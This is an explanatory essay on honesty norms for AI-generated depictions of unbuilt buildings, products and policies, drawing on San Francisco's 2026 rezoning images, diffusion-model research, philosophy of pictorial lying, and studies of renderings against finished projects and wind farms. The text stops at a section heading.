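# Honesty norms for AI depictions of things that do not yet exist

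## What are AI depictions of things that do not yet exist?

Generative AI systems can turn a written request into pictures, video or text that show a planned building, an unreleased product or an untried policy as though it already existed. Architects, advertisers and campaigners made such pictures long before AI, but AI has made them cheap to produce. They now appear in public debates, where viewers may have to make a decision with no finished object to compare with the picture.

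San Francisco saw a burst of AI pictures of rebuilt neighbourhoods in 2026. The City of San Francisco's *FAQ on Family Zoning Plan* describes a law, signed by the mayor in December 2025, that lets owners build more homes across the city. In July 2026 Brandon Pho reported for the local news site Mission Local that supporters and opponents of new housing were trading the pictures on social media. One idea was to turn the Marina, a waterfront district, into Miami. Another was a vast apartment complex along Golden Gate Park. In April an anonymous user had posted a picture of the Marina as a mass of high-rises and mockingly praised it in the voice of a YIMBY ("yes in my back yard", a supporter of more housing). Real YIMBYs called it an improvement on the neighbourhood, and some added their own ideas.

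Mark Hogan, a San Francisco architect, told Pho that "most of these AI images don't reflect what's feasible, financially or structurally." Sarah Jones, who directs the planning agency of neighbouring Marin County, worried about confirmation bias. Jones said that an opponent of density will see such a picture and become more opposed, while someone at ease with density will like it. The reception of the April picture fits that account, but it is one anecdote, and the story has no data on whether any picture changed a mind. The YIMBY activist Armand Domalewski thought it was too early to tell, and suspected that people might be tuning the pictures out.

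A *proposal* is a building, product or policy that someone plans or advocates but that does not yet exist. A *depiction* is a picture, video or description that shows a proposal as if it were real, and a *rendering* is a depiction that is a computer-made picture. The *requester* asks the AI system for the depiction, and the *audience* sees it and may act on it. The *basis* is the plans, measurements, tests or forecasts that support what the depiction shows. *Invented detail* is anything the depiction shows that the basis does not settle.

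Depictions differ widely in their factual basis. Pho mentions no plan or budget behind the April picture of the Marina. The city's renderings of the rezoning, in SF Planning's *Family Zoning Plan Development Visualizations*, take the height of the new buildings from the plan (65 feet, or six storeys, on part of Lombard Street), but the façades are an illustrator's guess. A notice on the renderings says that they are illustrative and show no actual development proposal. Opponents' images contradicted the plan. Before it passed, Dineen and Cheang described photoshopped towers along Ocean Beach, although the plan capped heights at 65 feet on transit corridors near the beach.

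A depiction of a proposal differs from a faked record, such as a photograph of a flood that never happened. A faked record misstates what exists or took place, so a sceptic can check it by visiting the site or asking a witness. A sceptic can check a depiction of a proposal only against the plans or other material it is based on. The EU's AI Act can cover both. It requires professional users to label "deep fakes", which it defines as AI content that resembles existing people, objects or places and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interpreted "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, including buildings and consumer goods. A photorealistic picture of an unbuilt block can therefore count as a deep fake if its likely audience would take it for authentic or truthful, even if nobody meant to deceive. That is a reasonable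 test for requiring a label, but viewers who learn that a picture is synthetic still do not know whether any plans support it.

The two kinds can also mix. A rendering becomes a faked record when it is captioned "our finished building". An altered photograph of a real house combines an existing building with an imagined renovation, like the "concept images" of a derelict Michigan cabin in Tangermann (2026), *Preposterous Real Estate Listing Uses AI to Turn Dilapidated Murder Cabin*.

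### How a generated picture acquires its detail

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. Given a text prompt, the model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, steering towards pictures that fit the prompt, until every part of the canvas shows something definite. It cannot leave the look of a wall undecided, for example. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that such models return a picture by design, even when the prompt contains terms the model does not recognise.

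The output depends on the starting noise as well as the prompt. In *DesignOrbit*, Tsai, Davis and Hariharan (2026) express this as x = G(I₀, c, ξ), where I₀ is a single picture of a design, c is a text prompt, ξ is the random noise, and x is a video that circles the building. Changing ξ gives the building a different back. Many rear designs fit the same front, and none of them is the correct one. This variation is useful to an architect choosing among ideas, but a neighbour whose garden faces the rear would see a definite wall and windows, and could not tell from the video that nobody had designed them.

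Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the internal state of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step run. Some questions concerned content the prompt specified, and others concerned content it left open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a" (it came out dark green). Accuracy stayed about level across the three steps for specified content but tended to rise for unspecified content. Answers about unspecified layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, which suggests that the model fixes these early. Textures, clothing and colours became readable later. The experiment covers one model, but it shows invented detail forming during generation without instruction from the requester.

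Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, sort such additions into objects, attributes and relations. For objects, a prompt for a street with cars may produce pedestrians nobody asked for. For attributes, a wedding cake may always be white and tiered, and for relations, a man and a dog may always be joined by a leash. They illustrate these additions without counting them, but other researchers have measured the direction in which the additions are biased.

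AI depictions can lean towards the typical. In *AI's Blind Spots*, Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025) had two models make 150 street views for each US state, each state capital and plain "USA". When the prompt named a state, both models depicted desert states differently from mountain states. Given only "USA", they produced big-city streets. By one measure of difference between sets of pictures, one model's "USA" pictures were about eight times as far from its Hawaii pictures as from its New Jersey pictures. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that generated pictures used in planning reflect "dominant visual tropes", and that cities risk their legitimacy when they treat such pictures as evidence without local authorisation.

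The details that models add also tend to be attractive, because developers tune many models on human ratings of which pictures look best. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewrote 300 ordinary captions to demand qualities people usually dislike, such as poor lighting. They tested DanceFlux, a model tuned heavily to general taste, and in about 64% of cases the picture it made from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than the picture made from the original caption. Google's Nano Banana followed such prompts far better, so the bias towards beauty comes from particular training choices and developers can reduce it. The bias also affects how models depict people. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) used prompts that never mentioned looks. Human raters found the faces from all 23 generators more attractive than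 photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

None of these experiments used a real planning proposal, but it seems fair to infer that their findings apply to one, since a picture of a new block contains streets, weather and passers-by like any other picture. The requester adds further bias by choosing which attempt to publish. Human illustrators also flatter projects. Jones told Mission Local that architects and developers generally show their projects in the best possible light and do not always show the surroundings.

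### One sentence and a six-storey block

A prompt such as "A six-storey apartment block with shops at street level, on a corner in San Francisco's Sunset district" specifies very little of what an audience would see.

| Part of the picture | What the sentence fixes | What the picture adds |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Six storeys | Height of each storey, width, depth, any stepping back of the upper floors |
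| Façade | Nothing | Materials, colour, balconies, the number and size of windows |
| Street level | Shops | Which kinds of shop, how busy they are, how wide the pavement is |
| Surroundings | A corner in the Sunset | The height and condition of neighbouring houses, parked cars, full-grown trees |
| People | Nothing | How many, how old, how dressed, in what mood |
| Light | Nothing | Season, hour and weather, and with them the shadow |
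| Viewpoint | Nothing | Eye level or aerial, near or far |

Much of the right-hand column would matter to a neighbour deciding whether to object. For example, at San Francisco's latitude a 65-foot wall casts a shadow about 17 feet long at midday in midsummer and about 118 feet long at midday in midwinter. If a model defaults to high summer sun, its picture will suggest that the building blocks little daylight, though the requester may never have thought about daylight.

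The picture may not even show the six storeys requested. *Architecture inside the mirage* (Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 architectural pictures that five generators produced in January 2025. The generators over-decorated simple forms, and several added floors to buildings in the plain, modern International Style. Newer models follow instructions more closely, and a requester can attach drawings or write a longer prompt, but this helps only if the requester knows the details of the building. Someone who has no design cannot specify the window spacing, but the picture will still show windows.

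### Existence, likeness and effects

An audience can be unsure whether the depicted thing will exist, what it will be like, and what effects it will have. A realistic picture hides all three uncertainties, but some matter more than others, depending on the case.

For a building with a filed application, the picture's likeness to the finished building usually matters most. The planning authority has to judge the scheme as it would stand if built, and the drawings settle its dimensions, so people argue about how it will look and fit into its street. In *What you see is not always what you get*, Downes and Lange (2015) found recurring mismatches between renderings and finished projects. For a building that nobody has applied to build, like the towers in the Marina picture, the larger doubt is whether it will exist at all.

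Makers often advertise an unreleased product after settling its shape but before knowing what it will do. A picture of a phone translating a conversation without a pause is a claim about performance, which may be false even if the picture shows the casing accurately. A buyer who pays in advance also risks the product never shipping.

The parts of a policy that do not yet exist are mostly its effects. San Francisco's rezoning law is in force and anyone can read it, but the buildings it permits do not exist yet. The San Francisco Office of Economic Analysis' *Family Zoning Plan* (2025) forecast that the rezoning would add between 8,504 and 14,646 homes over twenty years, depending on the housing market. The state had required the city to make room in its zoning for about 36,000. Even with strong growth, the more than 83,000 lots in districts of small houses would yield only about 4,200 extra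 homes by 2045, or one for every twenty lots, so any one lot is unlikely to get new housing. The office expected citywide housing prices to be 2.5% to 4.2% lower than they would be without the rezoning.

A picture of a Sunset street with an apartment block on every lot may therefore show something that is legal but very unlikely according to the forecast. The economists could publish a range with their reasons for it, but a single picture shows one outcome, complete and fully occupied, without indicating how likely it is.

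### From the Red Books to the prompt

Designers have long used pictures to sell their plans. According to Downes and Lange, the English landscape designer Humphry Repton (1752–1818) was the first to make before-and-after views systematically. He presented his schemes to landowners in albums bound in red leather, known as "Red Books", and made more than 400 of them, according to Goucher College's *The Red Books of Humphry Repton*. A watercolour showed the estate as it stood, with part of the scene painted on a paper flap that blended into the rest. Lifting the flap revealed the improved estate. The Garden History Blog's *Repton in a flap! Red Books and theatricality…* (2018) compares the effect to a curtain rising on a new stage set, and the stir it caused to that of computer-generated imagery.

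Repton was selling, and Google Arts & Culture's *Repton's Red Book for Sunderidge Park* records that he charged extra for the albums. But he based the pictures on walking the grounds and discussing them with the owner, who could check the "before" view from a window. Repton wrote that trees vary too much in size to serve as a measure of distance, whereas a horse, a sheep or a cow varies so little that the eye can judge by it. An image generator sets the size of both the trees and the animals, so the animals in its pictures may not be a reliable guide to scale.

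Cost and speed have changed most since then. In conventional rendering, according to Tsai and colleagues, someone has to model the design, assign materials, construct the surroundings and set up the lighting before the computer can produce a view. The person doing this work has to make many of the decisions that a generator now makes without instruction. In August 2022 the Brooklyn artist Zach Katz was already using DALL-E, an early image generator, to turn photographs of car-filled streets into pedestrian promenades. Fitzpatrick reported in *Meet the artist using AI to imagine better cities* that a scene could take 40 to 50 attempts and anything from a few minutes to a few hours, and that Katz had about 1,000 requests waiting, some from city officials.

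AI images have also become realistic enough to pass for photographs, unlike watercolours, and the person requesting one no longer needs a design, a site or a client. Domalewski remembers opponents of housing using Photoshop for the same purpose years ago, but that took some skill. Kat Scott, a software engineer in the Sunset, posted two AI pictures of San Francisco on a Monday in July 2026, one with Vienna-style social housing and one with only single-family homes. The next day Scott posted a third, full of luxury apartment blocks, chain stores and AI billboards. Scott was not proposing any of them, and told Mission Local, "It doesn't really mean anything."

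## Can a picture of the future be dishonest?

Scott's remark would excuse many pictures, but a picture of the future can still be dishonest. People do assert things with pictures, and a speaker's honesty depends on what the speaker knows and believes at the time. Philosophers usually define a lie as asserting something one believes to be false, and a person who posts a picture of an imaginary street may not be asserting anything. Some philosophers also hold that claims about undecided future events are not yet true or false, so a picture of a building due in five years may not be false. Neither point does much to excuse a developer who already knows the picture is misleading.

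### Lying and misleading without words

In August 1997 the British newspaper The Mirror printed a front-page photograph of Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed apparently about to kiss. The picture had been edited, and in the original Fayed was facing another way. The philosopher Emanuel Viebahn argues in *How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019) that the newspaper lied, even in the narrow sense that excludes merely misleading people. Someone who used a genuine photograph of two people facing each other to suggest that the pair were talking would only be misleading, and could truthfully reply that they had never claimed there was a conversation. The Mirror could not defend itself this way because it had plainly claimed that Diana and Fayed were facing each other.

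In *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*, Viebahn (2021) defines lying as performing a communicative act with some content, intending to communicate that content, committing to it, and believing it false. The act need not involve words. Committing to the content means accepting a responsibility to defend, if challenged, that one *knows* it to be true. A speaker who could consistently dismiss the question "Do you really know that?" has made no such commitment.

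Viebahn's main example is a dying patient who asks her doctor for news of her son. The doctor saw him in good health the day before but knows he died soon afterwards. "He's fine" would be a lie. "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would only mislead, since the doctor could answer a challenge by pointing out that she never claimed he was fine today. But the doctor could not dismiss the weaker question "What makes you think that he is still fine?", because she did suggest that he was.

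The distinction also applies to renderings. A developer who shows neighbours a six-storey block, knowing that the plans call for eight, cannot dismiss a question about the height. If the developer instead shows an accurate view that crops out the house next door, they could reply that nobody claimed the house was absent.

Older definitions of lying require the liar to *say* the false thing, which would rule out most lies with pictures. Viebahn replies with the example of a gardener who has had a terrible crop but boasts of having tomatoes coming out of her ears. She seems to be lying about the crop, although her literal words are about her ears. Pepp (2022), in *What Is the Commitment in Lying*, agrees that commitment is a promising idea but argues that Viebahn does not adequately explain it. One worry is that a determined liar can nearly always find a pedantic excuse. Even the doctor who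 said "He's fine" might protest that she was only guessing. The wording and tone of a sentence usually show that such a reply is false, but a picture has no grammar to settle the matter, so "it was only an artist's impression" is harder to refute.

In an experiment with 623 participants, *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies* (Viebahn and Wiegmann, 2023) found that the everyday use of "lie" extends to pictures. Many people think misleading is morally better than lying. *Lying, Misleading and Fairness* (Viebahn) disputes one explanation of why, that only liars treat their linguistic community unfairly, but accepts that the two can differ morally. The exact border between them matters less to the audience of a rendering than to philosophers, since a neighbour who skipped a hearing because of a picture has lost the same chance to object whether the picture was a lie or merely misleading.

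A picture also needs context before anyone can call it true or false. *How to Do Things with Pictures* (Mitchell, 1994) borrows an example from the philosopher John G. Bennett. A postcard labelled "Diddle Beach" shows a sunny beach with a large modern hotel. A visitor finds sharp rocks, no sun, and no building within twenty miles bigger than a rundown gas station. Neither the picture nor the label could have misled the visitor alone. Together they work like a sentence, with the label as the name and the picture as the description. Likewise, a generated street scene is not a claim about the Sunset district until someone connects it to the district with a caption, a map pin or a remark at a meeting.

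### Predictions, promises and suppositions

The words around a picture also determine what kind of claim its user makes about the future. Here are five captions for the same picture of a six-storey block with busy shops.

| Caption | What the user is doing | What honesty requires at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine a block like this here" | Supposing | Viewers can tell that nobody is offering it as information |
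| "Our guess at how it might look" | Guessing | Very little, since a guess needs no evidence |
| "We predict it will look like this" | Predicting | Evidence that makes it more likely than not |
| "It will look like this" | Asserting | Knowledge, or something close to it |
| "We will build this" | Promising | An intention to build it |

The difference between the third and fourth captions is easy to miss. Cariani, in *On Predicting*, points out that "I predict that she will win but I don't know that she will" is acceptable, whereas "She will win but I don't know that she will" is not. Similarly, someone with one ticket in a large lottery may predict that it will lose but shouldn't flatly state that it will. A flat statement about the future therefore commits the speaker to knowing it, just as a statement about the past does. Listeners can ask "How do you know?" before the event happens, without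 settling whether the statement is true yet.

The standard for an explicit prediction comes from *Iffy predictions and proper expectations* (Benton and Turri, 2013), which proposes that a person may predict something only if they properly expect it, meaning that their evidence makes it more likely than not. The paper places predictions on a scale that runs from guesses up through hedged and outright assertions to guarantees. The further up the scale a speaker goes, the more they stake and the more credit they earn for being right.

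Speakers move down this scale with phrases such as "I think" or "probably", or with a hesitant tone. Pictures have no equivalent of "probably". As the first section explained, a diffusion model has to make every part of the canvas definite, so a photorealistic picture of a proposal comes across as "it will" unless something outside the image weakens that claim. A caption or the setting can do that. A loose drawing style can also help, because viewers can see that the artist has left things open.

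San Francisco forecasts about one extra home for every twenty lots in its districts of small houses. A resident could therefore reasonably predict that a given lot will stay as it is, much as someone with a lottery ticket predicts a loss. Someone who captions a picture of apartment blocks on every lot "Your street in 2045" lacks the evidence even to predict that outcome, let alone to state it as fact.

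Promises work differently, because they oblige the speaker to do something. Mitchell notes that mail-order companies use catalogue photographs to promise goods in return for money, and that architects use pictures to specify work and create contracts. What someone can promise with a picture depends on what it records. They can promise a colour with a colour picture but not a black-and-white one, and only rough proportions with a hand sketch that has no written dimensions. A photorealistic rendering can therefore commit its user to a lot, including things they never meant to offer. A developer who shows twenty street trees without intending to plant any is being insincere, even if a later owner plants them. A developer who meant to plant them but then went bankrupt has broken a promise but did not make it dishonestly.

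A speaker who makes a supposition does not put its content forward as information. Viebahn's example is "Suppose that the earth is flat." Scott's three pictures of San Francisco are also suppositions, if viewers understood them that way.

### A failed forecast and a lucky guess

Suppose a developer shows a picture of a planned block with every shop occupied. The developer has commissioned a survey of local demand, believes it, and captions the picture "expected shops". A recession follows and the units stay empty. The developer was wrong but did not lie, because lying requires believing the content is false. The picture was also not misleading when the developer showed it, if the survey supported the expectation and the caption presented it as an expectation.

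The second developer has no survey and no tenants, and has not thought about whether the shops will open. The developer puts up the picture with the caption "The new shops on your corner". By luck, every unit is let and the finished street looks just like the picture. The neighbours were still misled, because they thought somebody knew the shops would open, and some may have dropped an objection as a result.

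Whether the second developer also lied depends on the definition of lying. Under Viebahn's definition, the developer lied only if they believed the shops would stay empty. Under a looser definition from the philosopher Thomas Carson, which Viebahn discusses, it is enough that the developer did not believe the statement was true. Under either definition, the neighbours were wrong about what evidence the developer had. That evidence was already a fact when they saw the picture, so their mistake does not depend on whether claims about the future are true yet.

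### Four kinds of content in one rendering

Most renderings mix different kinds of claims. Suppose the developer of the six-storey block shows neighbours a photorealistic view from across the street, captioned "The corner after completion".

Part of the picture shows the site as it is today, including the width of the road and the bungalow next door. These details are already true or false, and a developer who knowingly widens the road is lying in the same way as The Mirror. Leaving something out can be as bad. Mitchell describes how the architect Le Corbusier removed classical pediments from photographs of Canadian silos, and a dome from a photograph of another building, for a 1923 book that praised the pure geometry of North American grain elevators. Such an omission changes viewers' beliefs when they would expect the picture to show the missing thing if it existed, as neighbours would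 expect it to show the bungalow.

The building in the picture is a claim about the current design. If the drawings specify cheap panels and the picture shows brick, the developer is misrepresenting an existing document. If the drawings leave the material open, showing brick as settled is misleading, even if the architect later chooses it. A later change made in good faith, such as one caused by a rise in the price of brick, does not make the earlier picture dishonest. But a developer who shows brick and already plans to switch to panels after getting permission is being dishonest from the start.

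The busy shops and the sunlit pavement are predictions about use and effects. The developer needs evidence for them and has to present them with no more confidence than the evidence allows. Cariani argues that a prediction has to come before the discovery, but not necessarily before the event itself. A friend can predict that Simona passed a test that has already been graded, as long as nobody in the conversation has seen the result. A developer with a finished shadow study has already seen the result. If the study shows the pavement in shade for most of the day, calling the sunshine "our prediction" would hide that finding.

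The remaining element is the mood, such as the warm light, the relaxed faces and the child with a balloon. Mood cannot be a lie by itself, because nobody can sensibly ask the developer "Do you know that?" about it, but it may still affect what people accept. Newman and Schwarz, in *Misinformed by images*, review evidence that even pictures added merely to catch the eye can make people more likely to accept a message by making it easier to process. Mood becomes dishonest when the developer uses it to convey something material that they believe is false. For example, showing warm evening light on a pavement in permanent shade is a false claim about daylight, though the same light would be harmless decoration on a pavement that gets evening sun.

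### Who speaks when a machine makes the picture?

When a developer draws the picture or pays an illustrator, it is fairly clear who is responsible for it. With an AI system, the case for holding the requester responsible begins with how people use pictures. Mitchell argues that an image's truth or falsity depends partly on its maker and partly on how someone, possibly another person, uses it. Cariani similarly distinguishes a person's prediction, which is an act and so can break a norm, from the "predictions" of a scientific theory, which are propositions that follow from it. An image generator's output looks more like the second kind. It follows from the model, the prompt and the random noise, and nobody has predicted anything until a person shows it to an audience. Viebahn also thinks that committing oneself to a claim requires an intention to do so, and it is doubtful that an image generator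 has one.

Someone who typed one sentence did not choose most of the picture, and cannot have intended to communicate the window spacing or the age of the trees. So if only the requester can speak, nobody meant most of what the audience sees. A chatbot may also add words of its own, such as "Here is how your corner will look in 2031", which makes the requester its audience. If the requester questions the claim, the chatbot can offer reasons or withdraw it, which from the outside is how a committed speaker behaves. Viebahn allows that his definition could fit other views about the role of intention. If only outward behaviour matters, the chatbot would be asserting. However, producing an answer does not make the chatbot responsible for it. A neighbour cannot hold a chatbot to its word, though the company that runs it might be answerable.

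The comparison with people who speak, write or draw for others suggests that an image system and its user both have a part in a deception. An interpreter does not vouch for the speeches she translates, but a manager who signs a letter drafted by an assistant vouches for all of it, including the sentences the manager skimmed. An illustrator who paints out the bungalow at a client's request shares in the deception, although only the client shows the picture to the neighbours. An image system is most like the illustrator, because its job is to supply detail that the client has not specified.

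On this view there are two separate exchanges. By publishing the picture without a caveat, the requester adopts all of it, including the invented detail, and is responsible for it to the audience. The system and the company behind it are responsible to the requester for any false idea the requester gets of how much of the picture is based on plans, and they also bear some responsibility for helping with a deception they could foresee. This seems the most defensible of the three answers, and it does not depend on whether a machine can lie. Unlike lying, misleading does not have to be intentional. Viebahn notes, following the philosopher Jennifer Saul, that even a piece of evidence can be misleading, and evidence has no intentions.

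### Certainty and basis

These arguments support a working test: **a depiction misleads when its overall impression conveys more certainty on a material point than its basis supports.**

The test looks at the overall impression, as advertising law also does, because a user can crop an accurate picture so that it misleads. It covers only material points, so an invented cat on a windowsill does not count against a picture. It compares how certain the picture seems with the evidence for it when it was shown, so the first developer passes despite the empty shops and the second fails despite the full ones. It does not require judging anyone's intentions, so an auditor could apply it to an AI system's output point by point. A requester whose picture fails can either get better evidence or present the picture with less confidence.

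It only partly covers one kind of dishonesty. The developer with the unwelcome shadow study might switch to a vague watercolour that conveys no certainty about sunlight. The watercolour misleads only if viewers take the vagueness to mean that nobody has studied the question yet. An audience at a public consultation may well do so, but showing this would require evidence about that audience.

A more serious objection is that the test would condemn all advocacy as dishonest. Campaigners for housing, parks or bus lanes show a future that may never arrive, and they show it at its best to make people want it. Few could produce a forecast to support the picture. The test would be hardest on those who can't afford surveys and shadow studies.

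An audience's understanding of the genre changes the impression it takes away. In 1933 the German artist John Heartfield made a photomontage of the Nazi leader Julius Streicher standing over a bloodied corpse. Mitchell observes that Heartfield was neither reporting an event nor trying to deceive anyone. Viewers could recognise a fiction that made a point about Streicher's character. Similarly, people who see a campaign poster headed "What if Irving Street looked like this?" can understand that it shows a wish. The poster conveys hardly any certainty that the street will be built, so the campaign needs hardly any evidence that it will be. But if the poster also shows a bus every two minutes, and the campaign presents that as what the plan would deliver, it needs evidence for that frequency.

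This reply works only when the audience recognises the genre. Oliver Stone's 1991 film *JFK* mixed real newsreel with imitation newsreel, and press critics complained that viewers could not tell speculation from record, even though it was a feature film with actors. Mitchell lists hand-drawn lines and inconsistent perspective among the signs that a picture is not a photographic report, and a photorealistic generator produces pictures with neither. The poster's heading is also lost when someone crops the picture and reposts it. An advocate who relies on the genre therefore has to make it recognisable to the people who will see the picture, including those who never saw the original post.

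## How closely have pictures of proposed buildings matched what was built?

Few researchers have systematically compared finished projects with the pictures that promoted them. Their studies suggest that conventional renderings mislead more through omissions and framing than through errors in how the buildings are drawn.

### Twelve projects in Sheffield and Dublin

Downes and Lange made the most direct comparison. They chose twelve landscape and architectural projects completed since 2005, including a suburban park, a play space, university buildings and a waterside plaza. Promoters had used pictures to explain each project to the public, and no design had changed much between picture and completion. The researchers analysed 28 pictures, one to six per project, and excluded bird's-eye views because the public generally cannot reach such viewpoints.

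Between 6 and 12 August 2010 they photographed the sites from as close to each picture's viewpoint as they could get, at about eye level. They laid a transparent copy of each photograph over the rendering to find the best match. In a step they call object mapping, they traced the outlines of buildings, trees, street lights and street furniture on both images, with a different colour for each type, so that a reader could see at a glance what had moved, changed size or disappeared. They also took notes on materials, people, traffic and weather.

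| Part of the scene | Recurring difference | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Lighter than the street would normally carry, or absent | Omission |
| Street furniture | Railings, traffic lights, signs, bins, bollards and security cameras missing | Omission |
| Existing structures | Tram power lines missing, or made less obvious by the camera angle | Omission and framing |
| Existing trees | Missing, or shown bare so that the new building is visible | Omission and choice of season |
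| New trees | In full leaf, and sometimes more mature than on site or of another species | Choice of date, or later design changes |
| Weather | Always dry and mostly sunny, usually in late spring or summer | Choice of moment |
| Viewpoint | Raised, or in water, among plants or in the middle of a busy road | Choice of viewpoint |
| Perspective and scale | Some background buildings at the wrong angle, and a wind turbine at the wrong size | False shape |

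Chimney Park, a playground in Dublin's Docklands, has a street along its edge, but its rendering shows no traffic. Parents would probably want to know about the cars before judging the scheme. The rendering of Jessop West, a University of Sheffield building, omits the tram power lines and roadside railings from the foreground.

The clearest false shape is in a rendering of Father Collins Park in Dublin, where the wind turbine differs greatly in size from the one on site. The rendering's viewpoint is also in the water, and it leaves out the lights, bins and electrical boxes. In a rendering of Tudor Square in Sheffield, the maker pasted in existing buildings as separate images, so their angles don't match the real ones. Perspective was most reliable when the maker placed a computer model of the design over a single photograph of the site.

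Most of the recurring differences therefore seem to come from choices about what to show and what to leave out, though Downes and Lange did not count how often each fault occurred. Checking a rendering's measurements alone can miss these differences. Every wall in the Chimney Park picture could be the right height, and the playground would still appear to be beside an empty street.

Downes and Lange point out that planting is often designed late and is among the first things cut when money runs short, so an honest picture may show trees that nobody plants. But many of the things missing from the pictures, such as a tram line, already existed when the pictures were made, so uncertainty about the future cannot explain their absence.

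This doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. A picture with fewer objects is quicker to make, and Downes and Lange suggest that its makers may also find it more attractive and more useful for sales. Some selection is unavoidable. MacFarlane, Stagg and colleagues (2005), in *Peering through the smoke?*, list the choices a visualiser must make, including viewpoint, season, weather, people and vehicles, and argue that each can change what a scene means to its viewers. Under the test from the previous section, omitting a litter bin is rarely material, but omitting a road beside a playground almost certainly is.

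The study's sample was small, and the researchers picked both cities partly for convenience. They judged the differences themselves rather than asking members of the public. They also excluded projects with major design changes, where the finished building probably differs most from its picture. Photographs from one week in August are weak evidence about the weather, so the stronger evidence of bias is that all 28 pictures showed a dry day. Some of the young trees may since have grown to match the pictures.

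### Do people react to a picture as they would to the place?

Object mapping can show that a railing is missing, but not whether its absence changes anyone's opinion. *Response equivalence* is the degree to which people respond to a picture as they would to the real place. *Predictive Landscape Portrayals* (Sheppard, 1982) reviewed research on response equivalence and on how accurately images reproduce a place's visual properties. Some studies had found high response equivalence and others low, and relatively few had examined the images themselves. Sheppard thought the crucial step was to connect an image's accuracy with people's responses, so that someone could estimate before construction whether a picture would give people an accurate impression.

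A picture can be accurate in its details without giving a fair impression of what is proposed. For example, a geometrically correct photomontage might make a tall structure seem small. A loose watercolour with the wrong number of windows might still give a fair sense of a street.

In *The role of computer visualization in the communication of urban design*, Wergles and Muhar (2009) studied a large square in Vienna that the city had remodelled. Half of their 76 participants visited the finished square, and the other half saw pictures of the proposal. The pictures were poor at conveying texture, movement, interaction and some sensory qualities of the design, but they conveyed some aspects better than a visit did because they drew attention to whatever was in the centre or foreground.

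That advantage also gives the maker some control over what viewers notice. Viewers may overlook a loading bay at the edge of a picture, even if the maker drew it accurately, while people walking through the square itself can look wherever they like.

More elaborate simulations may come closer to the experience of a place. Bishop and Rohrmann (2003), in *Subjective responses to simulated and real environments*, modelled a real urban park and animated a three-minute walk through it by day and by night, with moving vehicles and sounds recorded along the route. They found that simulation could give valid results for many aspects of how people perceive a place. The Vienna and park studies differ in too many ways to show whether traffic and sound explain their different results. Neither study isolates the effect of removing one material feature, such as the road beside a playground. Downes and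 Lange left it to future research to study how residents and planners would respond to the differences they found.

### The dispute over Scottish wind farms

In Scotland, members of the public complained that turbines looked smaller in pictures of proposed wind farms than in reality, and the argument went on for years. Scottish Natural Heritage, the public body that advised on landscape, issued guidance in 2006 based on photographs taken with a standard 50mm lens. Developers often joined several of these photographs into a wide panorama and added the turbines by computer. A panorama gives the correct perspective only from a particular viewing distance.

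The architect Alan MacDonald was a prominent critic of the pictures used to show proposed wind farms. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *The assessment of the visual impacts of wind farms* traces the debate over using single photographs instead of panoramas partly to a 2007 report by Architech, the animation studio MacDonald worked with. MacDonald's *Deception by Stealth* cites extensive field comparisons between the original pictures and the finished wind farms. The Telegraph reported his claim that, in the most extreme cases, a turbine could look four times smaller than in reality. The climate news site Carbon Brief then contacted Scottish Natural Heritage and concluded that the newspaper had misrepresented the agency's comments. The factor of four is a critic's figure for the worst cases, so it is weak evidence of the typical error.

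Better evidence came from *The Effect of Focal Length on Perception of Scale and Depth* (2012), a University of Stirling study that tested the standards the Highland Council had published in 2010. Researchers asked 346 people at six viewpoints to compare the landscape in front of them with photographs taken at seven focal lengths, and 334 (96.5%) thought the 50mm photograph made a chosen landmark look too small and too far away. The researchers chose views without wind farms so that opinions about wind power would not affect the answers. The result suggests that an unaltered photograph can understate size. The paper thanks MacDonald, among others, for contributing, so the study was not wholly separate from the campaign.

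Scottish Natural Heritage revised its guidance on wind farm visualisations in 2014. The Herald reported that the new guidance called for larger images and a longer equivalent focal length. In Scottish Natural Heritage's *SNH publishes new guidance on wind farm visualisations*, Brendan Turvey said the images would give a clearer impression but could never show exactly what a wind farm would look like, because weather, light and blade movement vary.

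A later English study, *Accuracy of wind farm visualisations*, tested developers' own pictures against finished wind farms. In 2015, researchers interviewed 134 people at three places in Norfolk overlooking either an onshore or an offshore wind farm. Each person compared the view with the developer's panorama and three new photographs, without knowing which was which. All 134 said the panorama understated the size of the turbines. Half said the 75mm photograph showed the size about right, the best result for any of the pictures. People who worried about the look of wind turbines ranked the pictures in much the same order as people who didn't, so hostility to wind farms does not explain the result.

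The panoramas came with instructions about viewing distance, but 97% of participants did not notice them. Enforcing that distance did not change people's judgment that the turbines looked too small. A developer could therefore get the geometry right and still give viewers the wrong overall impression.

One of the researchers also visited 11 of the developers' viewpoints. At eight, the pictures placed the turbines fairly accurately but made them look too small. Vegetation or other landscape features hid the turbines at the other three. From one of the developers' viewpoints, plants hid two of the six onshore turbines, but all six were visible from across the road, about three metres away. As in Sheffield and Dublin, the choice of viewpoint could mislead people even if the model had no errors.

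The Norfolk comparison set new photographs of real turbines against panoramas that were predictions, and no offshore panorama showed the layout the developer eventually built. The participants were passers-by rather than a random sample. These limits make the exact rankings less certain, but they hardly explain why every participant thought the panoramas understated the turbines.

### What generative systems keep and what they change

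A conventional rendering usually starts from a design with set dimensions, but a generative system can get the shapes wrong as well as leave things out. Researchers have published few figures on how often generated pictures of buildings contain these errors, and none of the 2026 tests below compares a generated picture of a proposal with the finished project.

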